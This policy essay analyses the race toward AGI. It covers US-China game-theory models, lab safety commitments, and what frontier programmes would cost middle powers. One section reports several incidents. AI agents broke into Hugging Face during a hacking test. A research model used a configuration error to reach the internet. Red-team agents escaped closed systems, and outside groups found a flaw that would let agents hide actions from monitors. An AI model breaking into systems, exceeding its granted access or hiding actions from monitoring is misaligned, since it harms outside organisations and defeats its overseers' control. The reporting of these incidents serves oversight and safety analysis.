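Some observers think that Beijing cares more about using AI than about reaching AGI first. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) mentions evidence that the United States may be more focused on developing frontier models and China on spreading them through its economy, but it cites only two press articles. The behaviour of Chinese developers gives the claim better support, since most of them publish their models' weights, which helps them win users but makes it harder to keep a decisive lead.

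The public evidence doesn't establish that China is racing for AGI, but it doesn't rule it out either. Chinese developers have far fewer chips than American ones, so they may concentrate on cheap, widely used models because they lack the computing power for anything else. Beijing could also be hiding a larger effort. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, suggests in a RAND collection she wrote with colleagues that China might see an advantage in secrecy.

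A country can gain a great deal from AI without being first. A state that quickly puts someone else's discoveries to work in its factories and armed forces may lose little by coming second. A RAND paper on national resilience makes the related point that a durable strategy depends less on how models are developed than on how people deploy them.

### The companies

For companies, profit is the obvious motive. Abraham and colleagues cite estimates that AI could generate $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion in economic value a year worldwide, so even a small share would repay a very large investment. Competition adds urgency. Google co-founder Sergey Brin has urged the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI.

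Company leaders also give political reasons. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both argued that democracies need to develop powerful AI before authoritarian states do. Amodei has written that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". They may well believe this, but as long as building AI is also in their companies' financial interest, outsiders cannot tell which motive drives the decision to build.

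Safety is a better test, because caution delays a company's releases and reduces its sales. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues in the RAND collection that companies are already cutting corners. He reports that outside testers now get a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held back a finished model for many months. He accepts that better testing methods explain part of the change. OpenAI also promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of superhuman AI, then disbanded the team in 2024. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a press report that the company never kept the promise. This evidence suggests that competition strongly influences companies' decisions when safety and speed conflict, though it doesn't show that they are indifferent to safety.

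### Would the first to reach AGI dominate the rest?

The most urgent argument for building is that whoever develops AGI first could gain a decisive strategic advantage. If AGI can do most human work, its owner can run many copies of it, some of them doing scientific and military research. The owner's economy and technology would then grow much faster than anyone else's, and that lead would make it militarily superior too. On this view, a country that comes second may lose its independence, so waiting to copy the winner is too risky.

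Katzke and Futerman identify two conditions for this to happen. First, the leap in capability must be very fast, because otherwise other states could keep up with their own projects, or see the danger early and interfere. Second, the AI must be able to defeat nuclear deterrence, because a state that can still destroy its enemy's cities doesn't have to obey, however far behind its economy is.

The second condition looks hard to meet. In the same RAND collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let anyone destroy a well-prepared nuclear force in a single attack or block its retaliation. The attacker could never test such an operation realistically, and one mistake could lead to the destruction of several of its cities. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver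 a bomb. Fearon worries more that AGI would help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction.

The first condition depends on whether AI can speed up its own development. At the recent pace of progress, America's lead of about six and a half months over China gives it better products and some military benefits. The lead would be decisive only if the United States could do more in those months than its rivals could later undo. People who expect an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI research and each improvement speeds up the next, think this could happen. Others expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, and to reward the countries that use it best. Whoever is right, leaders who believe the winner will take everything have a reason to race.

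### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

Two rivals can both prefer a slower race and still end up in a fast one. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In the original story, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both do worse than if they had stayed silent.

Abraham and colleagues build a simple model of AGI development. Two countries each choose either to keep a baseline pace or to accelerate and put less effort into managing risk. The country that develops AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm, c, which stands for accidents, misuse, loss of control or war.

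The model uses only letters, so this example uses invented values of A = 100, B = 20, x = 0.3 and c = 10. Each cell lists the American payoff first.

| | China keeps to the baseline | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| United States keeps to the baseline | 60, 60 | 34, 66 |
| United States accelerates | 66, 34 | 50, 50 |

If both keep to the baseline, each has an even chance of 100 or 20, for an expected value of 60. If only the United States accelerates, it has a 70% chance of 100 and a 30% chance of 20, for an expected value of 76, or 66 after subtracting the shared loss of 10. The United States therefore does better by accelerating whether China keeps to the baseline (66 instead of 60) or accelerates (50 instead of 34). China faces the same choice, so both accelerate and each gets 50, although each would have had 60 if both had kept to the baseline.

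A country that accelerates alone raises its expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 16 in this example. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than c. If c is larger than the gain, a country that expects its rival to hold back does best to hold back too. Any one of three changes to the example would make c larger than the gain.

| Change | Gain from accelerating alone | Shared cost | Can both hold back? |
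|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 10 | No |
| Acceleration is more dangerous (c = 20) | 16 | 20 | Yes |
| The second country gets more (B = 60) | 8 | 10 | Yes |
| Acceleration helps less (x = 0.4) | 8 | 10 | Yes |

Both countries may still race after such a change. If one accelerates, the other's best reply is still to accelerate, because the first has already imposed the shared harm on everyone. Each country therefore needs some assurance that the other is holding back. Abraham and colleagues argue that this makes it essential for each side to have ways to verify what the other is doing.

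The countries must also see the danger in roughly the same way, as the model assumes they do. If the United States believed that c was 20 and China believed it was 10, China would accelerate regardless, and the United States would do best to follow. Persuading only one government that AGI is dangerous would therefore not change the outcome.

The same reasoning shows why China's aims matter. Suppose China expects to do well as a follower, so its B is 60, while the American B stays at 20. China would then hold back if the United States did. But the United States would accelerate whatever China did, so China would do better to accelerate too, for a payoff of 70 instead of 62. To an outsider, both countries would look eager to race, even though China was only responding to the United States.

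### What happens when the choice repeats

Governments and companies often revise their plans, so Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Each country also gains from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. Because the choice repeats, the countries can agree to hold back and threaten to accelerate permanently if either one cheats.

We can extend the first example by assuming that each round without AGI earns a country 5 if both hold back, 4 if both accelerate and 6 if it accelerates alone. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, holding back is worth 105 in total and cheating is worth about 89. If the chance is 90%, holding back is worth about 61 and cheating about 65. With these numbers, the agreement breaks down once the chance passes about 60% a round, because a country that cheats when AGI seems near has little future cooperation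 to lose. An agreement is therefore easiest to keep while AGI still looks some way off, but that is also when governments feel the least need for one.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the two sides end up sabotaging each other. In his model, repeated play makes the rivalry worse, as do the prospect of new "wonder weapons" and the option of striking first. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds dangers that accumulate for both sides, such as misuse, the spread of the technology and AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. The two models differ on whether repeated play helps cooperation, but in both, a large shared danger can make restraint worthwhile.

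Both models treat each country as a single player, and Abraham and colleagues assume that governments set the pace of development. In the United States, companies mostly set it. A company whose AI system caused a disaster would suffer only part of the damage but keep much of the profit from being first. Suppose the full shared cost is 20, high enough that two governments could both hold back. A company that expects to bear only half of it would face a cost of 10, which puts it back in the prisoner's dilemma. Laws that make developers pay for the harm they cause would narrow the gap between the company's cost and the full cost.

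### The case against racing

Supporters of a race to AGI can accept that AGI is dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who argue against racing, first set out the strongest case for it. AGI could cure diseases and make people much richer, and a delay would postpone those benefits. Research on controlling AI may also need frontier models, both to study and to use as research assistants, so a slowdown could hold back safety work too. And if an intelligence explosion is possible, the first country to automate AI research may gain a lead that no one can close.

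Katzke and Futerman reply that these assumptions undermine the conclusion. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that rivals would then see an American project as a threat to their survival and might go to war to stop it. A system able to overpower every army would also threaten the country that built it if its makers lost control, and the rapid progress needed for such an advantage would leave them little time to learn how to keep control. Even if they succeeded, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, so a race begun to defend democracy could end it at home.

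They also show why a rational government might race anyway. Suppose that the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States stops, and considers that outcome just as bad as losing control. A government that cares above all about survival would accept the 10% risk and build. It would lose this reason to build if it were confident that China would not.

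Katzke and Futerman think a "trust dilemma" describes the situation better than a prisoner's dilemma. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and its rival gets 0. Racing against a rival that holds back means getting 2 instead of 10, so each country races only if it expects the other to.

This is the game that Abraham and colleagues find when the shared cost is high, so the disagreement with supporters of racing is about how high that cost is. Abraham and colleagues treat the prize and the danger as independent, which they list as a limitation. Katzke and Futerman mainly argue that the two grow together, because whatever makes superintelligence a decisive weapon also makes it dangerous to its maker. With x at 0.3 and a very large prize, both countries can hold back if the shared cost is more than about a fifth of the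 prize. Someone who thinks the chance of disaster is 1% will not accept that the cost is that high, but someone who thinks the chance is 30%, and that a disaster would be as bad as the prize is good, will.

Their argument is weaker on verification. They expect it to work because a project to build superintelligence would look different from civilian AI and would not yet be part of the economy. That is plausible for a secret government programme, but the companies now at the frontier train general models to sell. Their next product could be the step to superintelligence, and it might look much like the last one to an inspector.

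Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe, defined as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. Misaligned AI could take power, a small group could misuse AI that obeys it, or a country could start a war to stop a rival's project. Repeated shocks could also make societies collapse, and competition could lead people to hand over control to AI little by little. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one does not rule out the others. Several could also arise long after the first AGI, so the winner of a race would still face them.

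They admit that racing might make sense against an opponent that was certain to race. They think such certainty is unjustified, partly because a country's conduct affects what its rivals do. If the United States raced, Beijing would have good evidence that it had to race too. This is their strongest answer to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side takes the other's choice as given. The argument is also hard to test, because a government that sees its rival speed up rarely knows whether the rival would have done so anyway.

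### Could a faster race be safer?

Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when governments know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. A state that cannot judge a rival's strength or intentions tends to assume the worst, and may act early for fear of facing a stronger enemy later. She compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union's uncertainty about each other contributed to repeated crises. She argues that quick, visible development would shorten the uncertain period.

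She also expects AGI itself to help. Governments could use it to simulate how a blockade or sanctions would play out, and how an opponent would interpret a given move. Crises often escalate because each side misunderstands the other, so better forecasts, especially shared ones, could prevent some wars.

The argument depends at least as much on visibility as on speed. Kreps assumes that governments and leading companies can observe one another's test results and the scale of their training, even if the details stay secret. She acknowledges that this openness creates its own prisoner's dilemma, since a state that reveals its progress to a secretive rival may lose by it. She puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, but Brundage, in the same collection, predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If he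 is close to right, the uncertain period will be short even if no one tries to shorten it, and the pressing problem will be whether anyone has time to make the systems safe.

### When knowing more about a rival makes things worse

A mathematical model gives a less encouraging result than Kreps's claim that visibility calms a race. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states competing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each state decides how much of its research capability to devote to safety. Devoting more to safety lowers the chance of a disaster if that state wins, but also lowers its chance of winning. A disaster hurts both states equally.

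The result depends heavily on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. Both states are careful when luck matters a good deal, because cutting safety gains them little, but they have a strong reason to cut it in a very decisive race, where the smallest lead wins.

Learning about each other's progress can make the states more careful or less. If they discover that they are far apart, the leader has room to be careful and the other has little reason to take risks, but if they discover that they are close, both cut safety to get ahead. When luck plays a large part, the first effect is stronger and open information lowers the risk. The second can be stronger if the race is very decisive and the rivals are hostile, and the world is then safer if neither knows how the other is doing. Kreps's case for visible progress is therefore weakest for the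 race people fear most, a close one in which the winner takes everything.

In the model's most decisive race, when both states' capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the "enmity" between the two states, up to a maximum of 1. Enmity runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a state loses if its rival wins safely. The safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster, and each unit of safety reduces capability by one unit. The table shows the results for a few invented cases.

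| Leader's lead | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.9 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89% | 67% |
| 0.3 | 67% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% |

These percentages are useful for the pattern they show, not as forecasts for AI, because nobody knows the real lead or enmity in these units. A narrow lead makes the leader reckless, but at any given lead, the leader is more careful when its rival is less hostile. An agreement that left the loser with a good share of the benefits would therefore reduce the danger even if it didn't slow anyone down.

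Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning them out like sausages. The United States began a rapid build-up. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information could have prevented this costly build-up.

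The first atomic bomb illustrates the effect of decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, American and British officials were confident that a bomb was feasible, and the United States spent enormous sums to build one first. Some of its scientists feared that a test might set fire to the atmosphere. Calculations showed that this was very unlikely, but the worry lasted until the test. These cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they show that its logic can occur but provide little evidence of how often it does.

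In the basic model, only the winner's carelessness can cause a disaster. In an extension, the loser's work is dangerous too, and both states spend less on safety because each gets only part of the benefit of its own care. The extension fits AI companies especially well, because any company that trains a powerful model can have an accident, whether or not it takes the lead.

### When a leading company slows down

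By 2025 the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did so, according to Brundage. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its self-imposed Responsible Scaling Policy. It dropped an earlier pledge to pause development of a model if its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

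This is a reasonable reading of the race for one company, because a developer that stops while an equally capable and less careful competitor continues may make the world no safer. But the same rule would work badly if every leading company adopted it, because none of them would pause while they were close in capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the risk in a decisive race is highest when competitors are that close.

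Several months later, both OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some work. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped part of its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

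OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, after tightening security and barring internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days and also covered the company's internal use of its frontier models.

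OpenAI used the time to set teams of AI agents to work on escaping from its closed research systems. Some succeeded, finding unknown flaws in software that OpenAI uses, moving between systems and reaching the live internet. The company says it fixed these weaknesses and found no easy way for agents to escape while hiding from its monitors. On 22 October two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, described further flaws they had found in a trial review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since repaired all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not checked the repairs, The Straits Times reports.

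OpenAI's pauses followed failures in its own systems, and it didn't wait for its competitors to stop. This is better conduct than you would expect in a strict prisoner's dilemma. Self-interest may explain much of it, though, because a company whose agents break into other organisations can expect lawsuits, lost customers and stricter laws. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

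The stops also did little competitive harm. Eleven days is about a twentieth of the lead that American models have over the best Chinese ones, though American competitors are closer and a delay matters more against them. OpenAI itself decided when the repairs were good enough to start again. A company that will stop for two weeks to fix a known fault may not stop for six months over a danger it cannot yet measure while its competitors carry on.

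## Why do most states and companies stop short of the frontier?

The leading developers can keep building partly because customers pay them. A newcomer would have to spend on a similar scale for years before it had much to sell. In *The Moonshot* (2026), Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimates that a new frontier programme would cost about $500 billion over four years. His estimate is for a coalition of democracies, because he thinks no middle power could pay for it alone.

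### What a new programme would cost

Leicht's separate items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion.

| Item | Cost over four years ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Blackwell-class Nvidia chips and data centres for them, drawing 5–6 gigawatts | 275–300 |
| Payments to win over voters, industries and host regions | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Rented chips and public supercomputers for the early work | 25 |
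| Electricity, power plants and grid improvements | 13 |
| Use of foreign AI agents for coding | 3 |

Leicht bases his estimate on the compute that one major American developer already plans to add. The project would need less compute than that developer to serve users, because it would have few at first, but perhaps more for research. Leicht says he is no expert on chips or data centres and his estimate could be far off, though he expects the order of magnitude to be right.

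Some of his figures are imprecise. He allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but at the salaries of $5–8 million a year he quotes, they would cost at most $4.8 billion over four years. He allows another $40 billion for 3,000 technical staff, or more than $3 million a year each, because the project would have to pay in cash what American companies pay in shares.

Compute makes up more than half the total, so the accuracy of that figure matters most. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical cost of a large American data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, or about $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, including cooling and other overheads. Leicht's 5–6 gigawatts include overheads, so at Epoch AI's rate they would cost $150–180 billion, a little over half of his figure. He adds a premium for an inexperienced builder in a crowded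 market, but that premium would have to be 70–80% to explain the difference.

Newer hardware closes much of the gap. Foxconn, a Taiwanese company that assembles AI servers, expects data centres with Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips to cost up to $47 billion per gigawatt, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. At that price, 5–6 gigawatts would cost $235–282 billion, and the faster chips would provide more computing power. Leicht's estimate therefore looks high for Blackwell chips at American prices, but reasonable for a newcomer that buys the next generation.

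His $3 billion estimate for running power is probably too low. Foxconn expects electricity to cost $1.3 billion a year per gigawatt, which would come to at least $6.5 billion a year for the finished project. Correcting this would add only a few per cent to the total.

Renting the chips would cost far more than buying them. Google has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia chips, according to Huxiu's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report. That is about $100,000 per chip per year. At that rate, renting three million chips would cost $300 billion a year, as much as Leicht expects owning them to cost.

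The spending would continue after four years. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of servers costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run, or about $13 billion if the hardware lasts only three years. Leicht's data centres would hold roughly four gigawatts of servers, so maintaining that capacity would cost $34–52 billion a year. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In an interview with Reed (2026), Leicht said he expected every six months of delay to add about $100 billion to the price.

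Other estimates are much lower. Abecassis and colleagues, who propose a joint programme of mid-sized economies, project that in 2028 the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the leading cluster of chips $20.6 billion. These figures cover one run and one cluster, and exclude the costs of staff and experiments. They may also be too low, since Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Fairwater data centre, due for completion in September 2027, to cost more than $100 billion.

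### Spending without customers

Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing in October 2026 shows the scale of such costs for a leading developer. The company has committed to minimum future payments of about $417 billion, largely for computing equipment, data-centre leases and cloud services, according to Outlook Business' *Claude Maker Anthropic Files For IPO, Reveals $417 Bn Commitments* (2026). Its revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier.

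Even so, Anthropic had only just begun to cover its operating costs. Its $974 million operating profit in the second quarter was its first in the six quarters the filing covers, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). Anthropic warned that it can meet its commitments only if revenue keeps growing, and many of its customers pay by use without a long-term contract. Some investors cut their valuation of the company from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026) reports.

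A government project would take on similar costs with no revenue at first. Leicht told Reed that probably no treasury would happily pay its share, because nobody could say who would buy the model. He suggests that governments own the resulting company, as European governments did with the aircraft maker Airbus, and sell some of the shares later. Their stake would be an asset, but it would be worth much less if the project failed to catch up.

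A developer that nearly catches up has trouble selling its model, because customers who need the best model can buy the leader's and those who don't can download a free one. Leicht expects the cost of following to rise with the cost of leading, while most of the revenue goes to the leaders. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) adds that cheap Chinese open-weight models weaken the commercial case for spending heavily on another general-purpose model.

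### Companies that stepped back

SpaceXAI, which merged with Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, had the chips to compete but rented many of them to competitors. According to Huxiu, its contracts with Anthropic and Google are worth about $26 billion a year. SpaceX's total revenue in 2025 was $18.7 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Why is Anthropic Paying Elon Musk's SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month?* (2026).

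Musk's explanation was that the company did not need all of its capacity. SpaceX also told regulators that it had enough for its own models and its customers. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company struggled with mismatched chips and delays in the links between Colossus 1 and its other data centres. Huxiu reports that the mixture of chips made it hard to train Grok, SpaceXAI's model, so the company moved that work to Colossus 2. It also reports that the team for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, shrank from more than 20 people to fewer than five in a year.

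Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, suspects that the deals also served to raise income before SpaceX sold shares to the public. Musk has called the arrangement short-term and said he might take the capacity back, so SpaceXAI has not stopped competing at the frontier. But while chips are scarce, any company that uses its large cluster to train its own model gives up the rent a competitor would pay, and a mediocre model may never earn that much.

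Smaller developers have merged or added other lines of business. The Canadian company Cohere bought Germany's Aleph Alpha in April 2026, according to *Sovereign Compute* (2026). *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former member of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, treats the purchase as part of a consolidation among companies that struggle to compete with the American leaders. France's Mistral still trains models, but Brookings reports that the company has expanded into running data centres and hosting other developers' models.

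Most large companies never tried to build a general model. Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain’s first sovereign frontier model* (2026) reports that Lloyds, NatWest, BT, BAE Systems and others have instead agreed to help the London start-up Cosine design one for defence, banking and other regulated work. Cosine calls it a frontier model, but it will train on a public supercomputer under a £500 million government programme. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* says the programme offers each start-up at most a million hours of chip time, equivalent to about 114 chips running for a year.

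### What is a six-month lead worth?

If a country can download a model about six months behind the best, it gains only those six months by building its own, along with the assurance that nobody can take the model away. Whether the six months matter depends on the use. Leicht gave Reed the example of an American company that uses AI to discover a new material a few months before a European one. If both then need two years to bring a product to market, the head start is worth little.

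A short lead matters more when opponents compete directly. A bank whose defences are six months behind the attackers' tools may lose money every day. Leicht also thinks small leads could compound as factories and laboratories automate, because the leader would always be some months ahead in testing each product and using the results to improve the next.

The lag may also grow. *Against Comparative Advantage* points out that Alibaba kept the latest two models in its popular Qwen series closed, and that Meta did not publish the weights of its Muse Spark model partly because the model had crossed internal safety thresholds. Developers that spend billions on a model also want to sell it. Countries may be especially reluctant to trust a Chinese model for the uses where they most need a good one, such as defence, because no one can yet reliably rule out hidden behaviour trained into it by its developer.

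These doubts weaken the case for relying on open models, but the alternative is very expensive. Brookings reports that EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on purchases, or 13.6% of the EU's GDP. On those figures, Leicht's project would cost about 0.7% of EU GDP a year if the EU paid for all of it. As an illustration with invented figures, if losing foreign frontier models for a year would cost the EU 3% of its output, the project would be worth its price as insurance only if the chance of such a loss were above roughly 24% a year. If open-weight models could limit the damage to 1%, the chance would have to be above 73%.

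This calculation leaves out military danger and the value of the finished company, both of which favour building. It also assumes that the insurance works from the first day, although Leicht expects a frontier model only after about two years, if all goes well. Still, it shows why two governments that agree about the importance of AI can disagree about building it, if they differ on how far they can trust a supplier or how well they could manage with an older model.

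### Strategies short of a national frontier programme

The main proposals for middle powers rest on different assumptions about these two questions.

| Strategy | Proposed by | Assumption about the frontier | Assumption about suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import models and offer compute in return | Leicht | The best models matter a great deal | Contracts and competition can keep them reliable enough |
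| Align with one superpower | Chatham House | Access to the best models is worth some loss of freedom | The chosen power will stay willing and able to supply |
| Specialise in part of the supply chain | Chatham House | A state can benefit without owning a frontier model | They will keep trading with a country they need |
| Hedge across several suppliers | Chatham House | Near-frontier models are good enough for many uses | Any one may fail, but probably not all at once |
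| Keep a fallback model | *Against Comparative Advantage* | The best models matter most in security and some markets | Neither American access nor open models are certain |
| Pool resources to reach the frontier | Abecassis and colleagues | Falling behind will cost more and more | Model suppliers are unreliable, but chips will remain available |

Leicht calls his import strategy "compute for access". A government helps developers build data centres, and in return it negotiates a long-term agreement that guarantees models for its public bodies and sets terms for its companies. He distinguishes three dangers that need different remedies, two of which are price rises and rationing. A customer can resist higher prices if it can switch suppliers. Suppliers may also ration their service when computing power is short. Nobody can stockpile AI for such a shortage, so he recommends buying from many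 providers and building some data centres at home.

The most serious danger is a complete cut-off. Leicht argues that this would ruin the exporting country's reputation and its companies' business, so it should be rare. To cover the remaining risk, he suggests secure data centres for national security work and a shared fallback developer such as Mistral. The American cut-off of June 2026 weakened the argument about reputation. Such damage deters only a government that considers it, and Leicht himself says in *The Moonshot* that Washington did not seriously consider the effects on its allies.

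Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes alignment with one superpower as a bet that the superpower will keep supplying its partner. An aligned state gets advanced models quickly and avoids the cost of developing them, but it loses access to the rival bloc's technology and has few alternatives if its patron's priorities change. According to the paper, this can be the most rational choice for a state with acute security threats. The paper advises such states to put the terms in writing and keep enough experts at home to be able to end the arrangement.

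A state that specialises tries to make others depend on it. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, which gives the Netherlands bargaining power. Chatham House recommends concentrating on one or two such strengths and blocking foreign takeovers of the companies behind them. It regards Google's 2014 purchase of the British AI company DeepMind, for more than $500 million, as a major strategic loss for Britain.

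Owning a bottleneck is easier than using it as a threat. *Against Comparative Advantage* notes that a state gains leverage only if it can endure the American response, which could extend to trade or defence. A threat would also give the United States a reason to build its own substitute. Brookings advises middle powers not to treat their position in the chip industry as a weapon, and hopes that mutual dependence will restrain both sides.

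Brookings would rather see middle powers spend on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and railways, where buyers may care more about who legally controls a system than about its price. Governments could promise to buy from one another's companies, which would create customers without a large new fund. The EU's public purchases total €2 trillion a year, far more than any AI subsidy it has proposed. China is a strong competitor here too, since it installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

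Using AI also takes skilled people as well as money. Spring Fu, who runs a training academy at an AI university in Abu Dhabi, told Khaleej Times that a country can buy computing power quickly, but the investment sits idle without people who can use it. A government that puts its best engineers into a frontier project may have fewer left to help the rest of the country use AI.

Hedging suits countries with many such people. Japan uses American chips, cloud services and frontier models, and also pays for Japanese-language models for government work. Chatham House warns that systems from several suppliers are costly to combine, and that a state that buys from everyone may make all its suppliers suspicious.

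### The argument over a fallback model

*Against Comparative Advantage* argues for a state-backed developer that deliberately stays behind the frontier. The developer would improve on the best open models, while its country kept importing American models for as long as it could. A better fallback would limit the damage if access were cut off and give the country more bargaining power over price.

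The essay's title comes from the economic theory that countries should do what they are relatively good at. In 1969 the World Bank advised South Korea against making steel because it lacked iron ore, skilled workers and a large home market. South Korea built a steelworks anyway, and by 1981 the Bank was calling the plant's owner, POSCO, the world's most efficient steel producer. The essay concludes that a state can create an advantage it did not start with. One success chosen with hindsight is weak evidence for that, and a steelmaker, unlike a frontier AI developer, does not have to match a product that improves every few months. The essay's author had previously worked on the British taskforce that decided a national "BritGPT" was not a good use of public money.

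Leicht objects that a fallback model is useless in the situation that would justify it. If the United States keeps its best models secret, a follower cannot study or copy them and will fall far behind. If it keeps selling them, other countries should simply buy them. There is some evidence that followers depend on access to the leaders' models. Huxiu reports that SpaceXAI spent months training a coding model on the output of Anthropic's Claude, and that its engineers found ways to continue after Anthropic cut them off.

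But Leicht's argument considers only the two extremes. A supplier might double its prices, delay new models for foreigners or suspend service for a month, and a decent fallback would help in each case. His own import strategy includes a fallback for this reason. South Korea has shown that a middle power can produce capable models short of the frontier. Brookings cites a count of eight notable Korean models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China.

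### Can pooling make the frontier affordable?

Abecassis and colleagues think only a partnership can give mid-sized economies both a frontier model and control over it. In their view, importing models leaves these economies dependent, open models lag behind the frontier, and national champions duplicate one another's spending. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a shorter version of their case, compares sharing the cost of training to sharing the cost of writing a book, which each partner then prints for itself.

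They do not think the partnership would need to match American spending. They cite the cheaper models of DeepSeek and Mistral, and suggest concentrating on promising new methods. *Capability club*, from the European foreign policy think tank ECFR, also calls for middle powers to explore alternatives to the current way of building AI. Leicht thinks this is unlikely to work, because the companies with the most compute and researchers are also the most likely to find a better method.

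The available hardware falls well short of the three million chips Leicht thinks the project needs. The EU's planned gigafactories, which Abecassis and colleagues counted on for 2027, are also late. Brookings reports that the European Commission opened the tender only in July 2026, for up to seven sites with up to €10 billion of public money, and that the first should open around mid-2028. Seven sites with 100,000 chips each would provide less than a quarter of Leicht's total, and most of the chips would probably still come from American companies.

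In June 2026, the EU awarded a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn up to 2.5% of the capacity of its public supercomputers for a year, according to *Sovereign Compute*. The consortium must build an open model that covers all 24 official EU languages. The model may serve speakers of smaller languages well, but with so little compute it is unlikely to match the best models.

A larger coalition would have to survive attempts to break it up. Leicht expects the United States to offer individual members data centres or exemptions from its controls if they leave. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea could be relied on to join, since they value their ties with Washington. He would require members to commit most of their money irrevocably. If Washington stopped chip sales to the project, he would have the coalition withhold chip-making machines and materials in return.

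It would also need someone clearly in charge. Brookings compares Airbus with Gaia-X, a European cloud project. Airbus had its own capital, responsibility for delivering aircraft, and customers with binding orders. Gaia-X had a standards association and little money, and never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies.

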